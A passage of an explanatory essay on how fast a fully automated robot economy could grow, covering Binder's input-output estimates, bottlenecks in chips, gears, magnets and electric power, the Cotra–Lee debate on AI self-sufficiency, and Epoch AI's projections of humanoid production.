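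Economists' estimates of η run from about 1 to 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. With the same impatience, an η of 1 would give a doubling time of 1.4 years at emergency utilisation and an η of 2 would give 2.8 years, so the choice of η affects the doubling time as much as any of the engineering assumptions.

Von Neumann's result about interest helps explain why people might save so much. If an economy can grow at 0.59 per year, the real interest rate in a competitive market would be about 80% a year, a return few savers have ever been offered. Somebody who gave up $100 of goods now could have $180 worth a year later.

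Binder also argues that competition would push saving above what a planner would choose. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could both grow at 0.8 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have twice the productive capacity of the second after two years. According to Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder, competition makes it hard for anyone to hold growth back. The argument is strongest for military rivals and weaker for a country that trusts its neighbours, or for owners who already have more than they want.

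In his August article, Binder states that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That implies a doubling time of ten months with full reinvestment, which matches his results only before lags and costlier energy are included. With both included, an economy reinvesting about half its output would double in a little over two years.

### Other countries' tables

American statistics might be unusual, so Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with only 45 sectors for each. Germany has the lowest growth rate, 0.39 per year, which gives a doubling time of 1.8 years. Italy is at 0.45, Japan at 0.50 and France at 0.68. Binder excludes Ireland, where multinational firms book profits from equipment located elsewhere, and Britain, where the capital data look faulty. The remaining 16 countries average 0.54,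 a doubling time of 1.3 years.

The result for the United States is also 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed table. Using broad sectors lowers the result by about 11%, presumably in other countries too, because it averages industries that copy themselves quickly with slower ones.

The check makes it unlikely that an oddity in American data produced the result. But the ranking is strange, since Germany is one of the world's leading makers of machine tools. Differences in how statisticians value old capital may explain more of the spread than differences in how well countries make machines. The countries also have similar technology and accounting methods, so the comparison would not reveal an error common to them all. Binder couldn't find reliable data for China, the largest manufacturer.

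### Dollars in place of machines

In practice, input-output tables measure goods in dollars, though ideally they would count physical quantities such as tons of steel and numbers of lathes. They treat every dollar of machinery as interchangeable, so they can't show a shortage of one particular machine. If a chip plant needs a tool that only one firm makes, the model treats it as average machinery that any machine maker could supply. Determining whether such goods would delay other production requires a closer study of the supply chain, and more detailed tables would only partly help.

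The model also treats the economy as closed, although the United States imports many of its chips, circuit boards and machine tools. It counts the cost of these imports, but assumes that making them takes as much capital per dollar of output as American firms in the same sector own. Some of those firms design products and leave the manufacturing to Asian plants, so they own little capital, and this may make electronics look easier to expand than it is. But a single country could grow faster through trade, because it could buy scarce machines from abroad while it built its own.

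Two other simplifications make the estimate too low. The table includes American firms' purchases of advertising, legal advice and office space as if a robot factory needed them. The estimate also assumes today's production methods, which firms chose when labour was expensive and machine hours were cheap. Another part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets production methods change and finds faster growth.

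### Why most economists expect much less

Most economists who forecast the effects of AI expect it to add a few percentage points of growth at most. Binder cites the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu as an example. Binder's August article describes an estimate, evidently Acemoglu's, that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade. That would shorten a doubling time of 23 years by less than a year.

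The figure is low because the estimate treats AI as a tool that makes some existing tasks cheaper. If AI reduces costs by a quarter on tasks that account for 4% of the economy, total costs fall by 1%, and output can rise by about the same amount. This gain happens once and doesn't compound, because workers still do everything else and the number of workers hardly changes. Binder objects that the estimate also holds AI's abilities at their 2023 level for ten years.

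The economists Jones and Tonetti provide evidence that the remaining tasks matter. They calculate that about 87% of the growth in American private business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but no more tasks had been automated after 1950. They attribute this to "weak links", the steps in making a product that don't improve and so limit total output, however good the machines at the other steps become.

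Both sides can cite this result. It implies that improving AI on a limited set of tasks would bring limited growth, as Acemoglu expects, but also that most growth comes from extending automation to more tasks, and that full automation would remove the weak links altogether. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing economic models of AI, find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then replicate themselves. Automating research alone might not do so.

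Binder concludes that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen. Costs and delays alone, like the bottlenecks that Caplan expects, can't explain growth as slow as 3%. But even a fully automated economy would grow that slowly if its owners reinvested only about a twentieth of the output left after replacing inputs and worn-out equipment.

He also thinks that leaving a few tasks to humans would slow growth little at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers displaced from the other tasks could move to that one, and output could rise twentyfold before labour ran short. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, that would take about five years. The estimate depends on displaced workers being able to do the remaining work. Nearly everyone can load trucks, but if the remaining work were repairing the machines that make computer chips, few people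 could do it and the shortage would begin almost immediately.

### Who would buy the output

In von Neumann's model, factories are each other's main customers. Steelworks and machine makers sell to each other, and only a small part of the output has to reach households. The common objection that customers can't double their purchases every year is therefore about whether owners would want to keep building factories whose main purpose is to build more factories, not about what is physically possible.

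Ordinary demand could sustain this growth for a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is more than three doublings, or about seven years at a doubling time of 2.2 years. But households would have to be able to pay, and people who had lost their wages to robots might depend on transfers or share ownership. Once this demand was met, further growth would need some other purpose, such as an arms race, very large public projects or a wish to own more than one's rivals.

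Measured GDP could also grow more slowly than the number of factories. As machines make goods cheaper, spending shifts towards things that machines don't provide, such as land, live performance or human care. Binder avoids this problem by measuring physical output, arguing that military power and material living standards depend on how much an economy builds. His growth rates therefore can't be compared directly with most economists' forecasts.

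### A maximum and a forecast

The von Neumann growth rate is the maximum possible with given production methods. Introducing a repost of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, one forum user objected that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the calculation assumes that AI can already do every necessary job, that robots are cheap and that governments allow them to work, and it provides no evidence about how likely any of these conditions is.

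Binder also argues that governments couldn't prevent rapid growth for long, because a country or American state that banned the robots would fall behind those that allowed them, and some government would eventually allow them. He treats slow adoption as a minor delay, since nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050 anyway. Both arguments concern whether rapid growth would start, and they give little reason to expect it to proceed at the maximum rate. A country that allowed the robots might still have planning laws, strikes, land shortages and owners who preferred to spend their income rather than reinvest it.

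*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. Binder's rate of 0.32 with consumption corresponds to 38% a year, which would meet this definition if output meant GDP. The same calculation at current running hours gives 26%, which would not. The review warns against high confidence in explosive growth, partly because the forecasts apply models to conditions in which nobody has seen them work. Leontief's successful steel projection looked five years ahead in an economy that kept roughly its existing structure, whereas Binder's calculation describes an economy in which machinery has sixteen times its present share.

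## Which parts of the supply chain would have to close

Binder's growth rates apply to an economy that makes everything it needs. Robot makers today buy gears, magnets and chips from specialised firms, a few of which have no real competitors. If a robot economy made nearly everything itself but had to import one essential part, the supply of that part could eventually determine how fast the whole economy grew.

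### How imports limit growth

Suppose that imported parts make up a fraction m of each copy's mass, and that F tons of them arrive each year. Every ton of new factory uses up m tons of imports, so the factory can add at most

F / m tons a year.

If m, the imported share of a new factory's mass, is 4% and 4 tons of imports arrive each year, the factory can add at most 4 / 0.04 = 100 tons a year. A 4% import share corresponds to 96% closure, the highest figure in the early studies of space factories. The limit doesn't depend on the factory's present size, so a factory of 100,000 tons could add no more in a year than one of 1,000 tons.

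At first the limit has no effect. A factory that would otherwise double every year grows at a continuous rate of 0.69 per year, so it adds less than 100 tons a year until it weighs about 144 tons. After that it adds 100 tons every year, and growth is linear. It takes ten years to grow from 1,000 tons to 2,000, and another twenty to reach 4,000.

Wear makes the limit stricter because repairs need imported parts too. If a tenth of the factory wears out each year and the replacements also contain 4% imports, a 1,000-ton factory uses all 4 tons of its yearly imports on replacements and can't grow any larger.

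| Years | No import limit (tons) | 4 tons of imports a year | 4 tons a year, with 10% wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 191 | 182 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 591 | 452 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 1,091 | 668 |
| 20 | 105 million | 2,091 | 878 |

Reducing the import share prolongs exponential growth only modestly. Halving it to 2% doubles the limit, but a factory that doubles every year reaches the new limit just one year later. Cutting the share a thousandfold, to 0.004%, postpones linear growth by only ten years.

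The formula also works for numbers of parts instead of tons. Epoch AI estimates that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers (a type of precision gear) a year and that a humanoid robot needs six. That is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers buy every reducer.

### Stockpiles, growing suppliers and redesign

A stockpile postpones the limit. If imports make up 4% of a factory's mass, a 400-ton stockpile is enough for 10,000 tons of new factory. A 100-ton factory that doubles every year would use up that stockpile in under seven years, and one twice as large would last only about a year longer.

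An outside supplier can remove the limit only if it grows at least as fast as the factory. Otherwise the factory's growth rate eventually falls to the supplier's. If the supplier doubles every four years, the factory will eventually do the same, whether the import share is 4% or 0.4%. A smaller share only lets the factory grow larger before it slows down.

Engineers could also change the design to need fewer imports. If they halved the imported share every year, four tons of imports would support twice as much new factory each year as the year before, and growth could remain exponential. The difficulty depends on the part. Replacing a copper cable with an aluminium one is easy, but nobody has an equally simple substitute for an advanced chip.

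A part that the economy makes slowly is less of a problem than one it can't make at all. If a machine takes two years to deliver but the economy can build more of the plants that make it, it can start more of those plants earlier and accept somewhat slower growth. If it can't build those plants, spending within the economy won't raise the limit on the supply of machines. Much of the disagreement about chips is over which of these cases applies.

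### Advanced chips and lithography machines

Every robot worker needs computing power, either in its own body or in a data centre. A single advanced chip plant costs more than $10 billion, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025), and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes many of the most advanced chips, typically spends 30 to 50% of its revenue on new plant and equipment. Under Rock's law, which the article attributes to the Intel board member Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years. The cost rises with each new generation of chips, so an economy that kept copying the same plant wouldn't necessarily face the increase.

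The most specialised equipment in these plants is the lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes machines that use it. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* gives a lead time of 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine and puts ASML's output at about 65 a year, though elsewhere it gives 65 as a quarterly figure, so the number is a rough guide. At 65 a year, if a new plant needed 13 machines, the world could equip five plants a year, however much money chipmakers had.

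According to the post, AI could do the engineering in a chip plant 100 to 1,000 times faster and could train repair technicians quickly, but ASML would still have to wait for its specialised suppliers, each with its own limits on production. The post's scenario has AI replacing office workers but no humanoid robots. A robot economy could also use robots in the factories of ASML and its suppliers, so the post's conclusion doesn't directly apply to full automation.

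According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, growth based on better chip technology would probably involve the United States and other countries in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A single country that wanted a closed robot economy would have to keep trading with the others or learn to make what they make.

Chips already limit the growth of AI. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* says TSMC is slowing the construction of AI data centres because it hasn't committed to as much new capacity as OpenAI's plans would require. It adds that the shortage has probably already cost the largest technology companies a lot of revenue. However, a cautious firm can cause a shortage even when it is physically possible to expand faster. The shortage is therefore good evidence that a lack of chips can delay other investment, but weak evidence of how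 fast chipmakers could expand if they tried as hard as possible.

### The argument over whether chips would be the bottleneck

In 2026, Binder and several readers debated the question in the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One reader had assumed that advanced chips would probably be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's physical capital, and that doubling chip production every year with present technology might be difficult. After more thought, the reader doubted that chips would prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion, but still wanted to see the problem analysed.

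Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chip production is only a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that an economy can compensate for long lead times by making the sector larger. He was asking how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of industries, rather than how quickly today's industries could change. He acknowledged that he hadn't studied chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

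The reply was that everything depends on whether very large spending can speed up an extremely complex industry with long lead times. Chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling even if they weren't during the first. Import limits take effect late like this because existing plants could supply a small robot economy until its needs exceeded their output.

Another reader separated the most advanced chips from the rest. The EUV machines used to make the most advanced chips might be hard to multiply, but manufacturers could probably expand production of older chips, which have larger features, much more easily. Older chips do less computing for the same electricity, so the economy would need more of them and more power stations. These chips would be better suited to controlling a robot's motors and sensors than to running the large AI models that might control the robot.

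A rough calculation supports Binder on lead times. Electronics makes up 6.4% of output in his fastest-growing mix. Suppose that it also accounts for 6.4% of the whole chain's payback time, which is 1.69 years at his rate of 0.59, and that all of it takes two years longer to enter use than he assumed. The growth rate then satisfies

g × 1.69 × (0.936 + 0.064 × e^(2g)) = 1,

which gives about 0.53. The doubling time rises only from 1.2 years to 1.3. With four extra years of delay it would be about a year and a half.

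This result depends on the robot economy building its own chip plants. It assumes that the economy can build any number of them if it starts early enough, and input-output tables can't show whether that is true.

Chips' small share of capital also depends on how much computing a robot worker needs. Binder concedes that computing costs 1,000 times higher than he assumes could strongly slow growth, although he expects costs to fall. Robots and computing together account for about 0.09 years of his 1.27-year payback time before lags. If a third of that is computing, a hundredfold increase, which is within the plausible range of the estimate he uses, would add about three years to the payback time and raise the doubling time from 11 months to about three years. So chips are a minor cost only if AI systems can replace workers with roughly as much computing as Binder assumes, even if chip plants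 can multiply freely.

### Precision gears and bearings

An electric motor turns fast but with little force. A reducer is a set of gears that trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid robot typically contains 20 to 40 reducers. Epoch AI identifies them as the part closest to limiting robot production because they have to be small and accurate.

Reducers are much easier to make than chips. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres, about a thousand times coarser than the nanometres used in chipmaking, and don't need clean rooms. Chinese firms already accept lower profits to expand quickly, and they work close to their suppliers and customers. Epoch AI thinks output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027.

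More complex hands would make the shortage worse. Each hand of Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints. If most manufacturers adopted hands that complex, the number of reducers per robot could at least triple, and many would be smaller than existing suppliers are equipped to make. Robots with simple grippers need far fewer. Epoch AI points out that the robotics firm Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers and better software, so AI may partly make up for a shortage of these gears.

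Bearings are even less likely to limit growth. The world makes tens of billions a year, enough for robot production to grow a hundredfold without using most of the supply. The same goes for cameras, batteries, wiring and motion sensors. But these comparisons cover only robots, and a robot economy would also need bearings for mills, pumps, trucks and machine tools, which make up far more of its machinery than robots do.

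### Magnets

Small, powerful motors usually contain magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Magnets that have to work at high temperatures also need dysprosium, a rare earth metal that makes up 2 to 4% of their mass. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. A robot economy anywhere else would have to import it at first.

Known reserves of rare earth ore would last more than 230 years at the present rate of mining. But dysprosium occurs mixed with much larger amounts of other rare earths, in proportions that miners can't change. At five to ten times today's demand for magnets, nobody would want most of the other metals. Miners would have to extract and process 50 to 100 times the mass of the dysprosium they wanted, then store or discard the rest. Binder estimates that mining would need four times as much capital per ton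 of metal if the economy were five times today's size, and seven times as much if it were ten times today's size.

This would be expensive for magnet makers but would add little to costs across the economy. In Binder's model, rare earths presumably belong to the same group of ores as iron, gold and silver. If mines for the whole group needed ten times as much capital, the doubling time would rise from 10.6 months to 11.7, before allowing for other depletion or lags.

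Designers could also avoid dysprosium. Ferrite magnets use no rare earths, but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size, so motors that use them are heavier or weaker. Some motors need no permanent magnets. Extra weight matters far more in a robot's wrist than in a pump bolted to the floor, so an economy short of dysprosium would reserve it for robots and use motors without it elsewhere.

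### Electric power

In the fourth part of his series, Binder looks for the sector that is slowest to reproduce itself. His method starts from the input-output equation

Mx = (1/g)x,

where M stands for the matrix (I − A − D)⁻¹B from the first part. Each entry of M is the output of one sector needed to build and maintain the capital behind one unit of another sector's yearly output. An entry on the diagonal is the amount of a sector's own output needed to expand that sector, including what it supplies indirectly through steel, machinery and so on. Binder calls it the sector's payback time.

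No entry in M is negative, so the whole economy's payback time, 1/g, can't be shorter than any single sector's. If power stations need 1.6 years of their own output to produce another set of power stations, the economy can't grow faster than about 0.63 (1/1.6) per year, even if everything except electricity is in unlimited supply.

The table gives Binder's results for plants that run day and night. He assumes that robots have replaced human labour and removes capital that exists only to serve people. These assumptions give a higher growth rate with fossil fuels than in his main results.

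| Sector | Payback time today (years) | Payback time with solar electricity (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.082 | 1.566 |
| Oil and gas | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Whole economy | 0.87 | 2.1 |

An energy sector has the longest payback time in both columns, so Binder describes energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. But the first column supports this only weakly. The payback time for oil and gas is 0.111 years, only slightly longer than for machine tools, and would permit growth of 9 per year. The economy's actual maximum with fossil fuels is 1.15 per year.

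The whole economy grows so much more slowly than any one sector could because the sectors depend on one another. Suppose an economy has two sectors, electricity and machinery, and adding a dollar a year of output in either takes 10 cents of its own output and 90 cents of the other's. Counting only its own output, each sector has a payback time of 0.1 years and could grow at 10 per year. But each dollar a year of new output takes a dollar of present output from the two sectors together, so the economy can grow at only 1 per year.

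Solar power limits growth much more. If the economy runs entirely on electricity from today's solar panels, power generation alone limits growth to 0.64 per year, and the whole economy grows at 0.48. It then doubles in 17 months, compared with seven months for the economy that runs on fossil fuels. Direct estimates suggest that present energy systems take around a year to produce the energy used to build them. That is shorter than the 1.6 years from the tables, and by itself it would allow doubling in about eight months. The two figures are still fairly close, which is a useful check because the direct estimates count the energy in materials instead of dollars.

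Power would also be slow to expand at first. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that electricity and other utilities would take 2.4 to 4.3 years to double from their present size, even before construction delays, while machinery and metals would double within months.

Even free energy would raise Binder's maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, reducing the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. An economy powered by today's solar panels would presumably reach the same rate with free energy, a much larger improvement because it starts from a lower rate. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth.

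### A solar grid that could double in weeks

Binder then asks how quickly a power system could copy itself if it were designed almost entirely for speed. He assumes decades of engineering progress, but no machines that place individual atoms. A standard solar panel has to last about 25 years outdoors, and most of its mass is there to protect it. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough.

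His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. Two thin layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well, generate the electricity. Batteries made mainly from iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry electricity up to 1,000 kilometres.

The energy payback time is the time a system takes to generate the energy used to build it. Binder's full system, with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre line, has a payback time of 10.4 days if making materials takes as much energy as it does now.

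That figure leaves out the factories that make the system. At a growth rate of g per day, the average machine is only 1/g days old, so a fast-growing economy has little time to spread the energy cost of its machines over their output. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 16 days to process as much energy, in the form of finished metal, as went into building it. Adding up all the processes gives a payback time of 10.4 + 154g days. Since g multiplied by the payback time must equal one,

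154g² + 10.4g = 1,

and g is about 0.054 per day. The power system can then double in 13 days at best, instead of the seven it would need if factories were free.

| Design | Energy payback (days) | Shortest doubling time, with factories (days) | With production and construction delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
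| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

Transport between plants would add delay, but Binder finds that the doubling time would still be about a month or less even with a 12-day wait at every link. Replacing his lightweight factories with ones as costly as today's would raise the 13-day figure to 32 days. The design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium once world power had doubled a few times from its present level, although seawater contains more iodine and a different panel might avoid caesium.

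Several parts of the design remain unproven. Nobody has deployed this kind of perovskite panel at scale, and researchers have tested the battery's proposed catalyst for hundreds of hours, not a year. Binder used an AI model to estimate the size and construction time of the factories. The broad conclusion is more reliable than the number of days, because no single component accounts for most of the energy.

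These doubling times are limits for the power system alone. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably wouldn't make the economy double much more slowly, but vehicles, robots and chips might, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from physics. His calculation makes it unlikely that energy would permanently limit the economy to doubling every year or two, but it doesn't show that the rest of the economy could double in weeks.

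### Maintenance, repair and human skill

All of these estimates assume that machines have replaced people, including those who repair the machines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion published in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree strongly about when that will happen. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI.

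Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that, with the factories, mines, chip plants and robots they operate, can keep increasing their own numbers without physical or mental work from people. If everyone died in a plague, these systems could maintain their power stations, repair what broke, mine quartz and turn it into new chips. This would require the whole supply chain to close, including labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10%, gives a median estimate of 50 years, and thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

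Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that inadequate AI limits humanoids more than inadequate bodies do. If so, better AI could make robots useful quickly, and manufacturers already produce thousands of bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from adequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Hands also heal, and people can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days.

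Frequent repairs would lengthen a robot's payback time. Binder's $30,000 robot earns about $5,000 a week and pays for itself in six weeks. If it needed $3,000 of repairs every week, it would take about 15 weeks. If nobody could repair a badly worn joint, the robot might wear out after a week, before it had paid for itself.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable ones. His main evidence comes from simpler robots. Six years before the discussion, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that travel at four miles an hour, already worked well. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, perhaps because of repairs, human labour and thin profits. Waymo's driverless cars also took far longer to become reliable than early progress suggested.

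These cases are good evidence that building a reliable product takes time, but weaker evidence about a world with much more capable AI, where designers could improve robots faster and investors would have more reason to pay for them. Cotra would extrapolate from production figures once everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but doesn't think anyone can predict when the robots will become reliable.

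The chip industry also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and rarely write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the industry disappears, leaving only machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong when the settings are wrong.

Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating chip production would be profitable. She adds that future systems may learn well enough to start from textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first reply depends on the work being valuable enough to automate before it becomes essential, which is likely for TSMC but less so for an obscure valve supplier. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, raised much the same objection.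 Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would eventually do the many jobs that nobody had automated separately.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people a nearly automated economy would need. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of workers, but thinks a few thousand might eventually be enough. Lee expects the number to stay far higher because the remaining jobs are spread around the world. If a robot in a Chilean mine can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%. He expects most workplaces to pair cheap, specialised machines with a few people who carry parts and make repairs.

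Rapid growth doesn't require self-sufficiency, however. Binder argues that displaced workers could do the remaining jobs for a while. AI could instruct them using cameras and earpieces, which Lee expects to be possible at least a decade before robots can do everything. Forethought likewise expects a stage of AI-directed human labour before fully autonomous factories.

Scarce skills would be a tighter limit. If every lithography machine needed ten expert technicians, and training could increase the number of technicians by only 20% a year, the number of working machines couldn't grow faster than that for long. The shortage would limit growth in the same way as a part imported from a slow-growing supplier. Better AI instruction might speed up training, but nobody has shown that it can replace years of experience with rare faults.

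### Which links bind most strongly

Maintenance and repair are the parts of the supply chain that most clearly still depend on people. Even highly automated factories need them, and Cotra and Lee agree that AI systems depend on millions of people today. The evidence on how long this will last is much weaker, because their forecasts rest mainly on judgement and comparisons with other machines.

Electric power comes second and has the best numerical evidence. Input-output tables suggest that with present solar technology the economy would take more than a year to double, although direct energy estimates suggest it could grow somewhat faster. The need for power would slow exponential growth but not make it linear, as a missing part would, because a robot economy could build its own power stations.

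Advanced chips rank third. They already hold back the construction of data centres, and EUV machines come from a single firm with long lead times. Binder's argument from chips' small share of capital is persuasive if robots can run the whole chip supply chain and need only modest computing power, but neither condition is certain. A detailed supply-chain study would be more likely to change the rank of chips than that of any other link.

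Precision gears rank fourth because they could limit robot production for the first few years, but making more of them requires only familiar kinds of machining. Magnets rank fifth because a dysprosium shortage would mostly mean higher costs and heavier motors. There is little evidence that ordinary bearings would limit growth.

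## Getting started from today's factories

Binder's steady growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no country has that mix. In the United States, machinery's share of output would have to be about 16 times what it is now. Robots are a tiny part of industry, and Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A doubling time of one year is therefore a poor guide to the first few years, when growth depends on how fast robot makers can expand and how long the rest of industry takes to change.

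### Robots made in 2025

In a study published in April 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of Epoch AI estimated how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making demand for them almost unlimited. They assumed that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers would run the expansion. They left out superintelligent management and robots that help to build robots, so their figures cover only the period before robots contribute much to their own production.

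| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If these trends continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that projection, because going from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers want today's humanoids for research or publicity, since the machines can't yet do much useful work. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable because companies buy them for inspection and security. Robot arms have the slowest growth because their market is mature, though factories could make more.

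### Expansion in wartime

Epoch AI looked mainly at wars to see how much a surge in demand could speed up production. The table gives the factor by which yearly production grew before and after each shock, and the doubling time that the factor after the shock implies.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8.1 months |
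| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 5.6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 12.9 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 times | 5.4 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

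In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. With the same acceleration, quadruped production would double every 5 to 8 months, and production of arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

This method is less convincing for products whose output is already growing quickly. Denain and Rivière suppose that humanoid production slows to a nine-month doubling time by the end of 2027, when makers would be producing about 200,000 a year. A demand shock then would shorten the doubling time to between 4.9 and 6.6 months, and a doubling time of 4.9 months would be shorter than any in the table. Three years of such growth would bring production to 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

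The wartime cases could be too optimistic, because governments redirected whole industries by command, or too pessimistic, because a robot that replaced most manual labour would be worth far more than a tank. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

### Factories, workers and gears

Epoch AI gets lower figures by looking at what factories would need. New plants take at least six months to build in China and usually much longer in the West, so production can't rise far above its trend until the first new plants open. Western firms could save time by converting car plants. Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville took eight to ten months to switch from combustion-engine to electric vehicles.

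The estimate of factory space relies heavily on a single plant, RoboFab, owned by the robot maker Agility. It covers 70,000 square feet and makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, but Agility's target is 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume that it will reach about 60% of the target, which is 12 to 40 times its current output. The plant would then make 0.09 robots per square foot per year, close to the density of car production. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's Texas factory.

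Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. But RoboFab expects to employ 500 people, and at the same ratio of staff to floor space, all the plants together would need nearly 800,000. Larger plants should need fewer people per robot, and most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so labour probably wouldn't be the main obstacle.

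High-precision reducers would run short first. Each humanoid in the calculation needs four cycloidal reducers, a type common in elbows, and the world makes about 2 million a year. That is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 figure. The supply of planetary reducers sets the same limit.

With more gears, output could rise only until other parts ran short. Present supplies of torque sensors and precise position sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors for about 4.5 million. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take 20 times as many of the scarcest gears, eight times as many of these sensors and about twice as many servo motors. Public data on these parts are poor, and the true supplies are probably larger.

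Taking factories and parts together, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. To grow from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to the plausible range, production would have to double every six and a half to eight months. That rate is for a single product, which gets its steel, electricity and machine tools from the rest of the economy. A whole robot economy would have to expand those supplies too.

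### Changing the mix of industries

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how the whole economy could shift towards construction, machinery and metals. It begins with a simple case, in which investors spend a share s of the existing economy's yearly output, Y, on a fully automated sector. That sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate g, so its capital, K, follows

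dK/dt = gK + sY.

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output requires κ dollars of capital, the time needed is

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s).

Suppose κ is 3 and g is 0.6. Americans now spend about 13% of GDP on structures, equipment and housing. If all of that went to the automated sector, output would double in 4.5 years. If investors provided only 0.1% of GDP, it would double in 12.5 years. Binder gets similar results, about five and twelve years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years because the new sector soon grows mainly from its own output.

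The simple case treats all investment as interchangeable, although a house builder can't switch to making lathes. Binder's full model therefore treats 71 industries separately. At each moment, an imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and what new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. Consumption stays at today's level, and new investment can use only the output left after consumption, current inputs and replacing worn-out equipment.

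The planner's ultimate goal makes little difference early on. According to the turnpike theorem, a result in growth theory, the best way to produce a lot of almost anything in the distant future is to move first to the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to the desired product only near the end.

Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy. The table shows how long each doubling takes, excluding construction delays.

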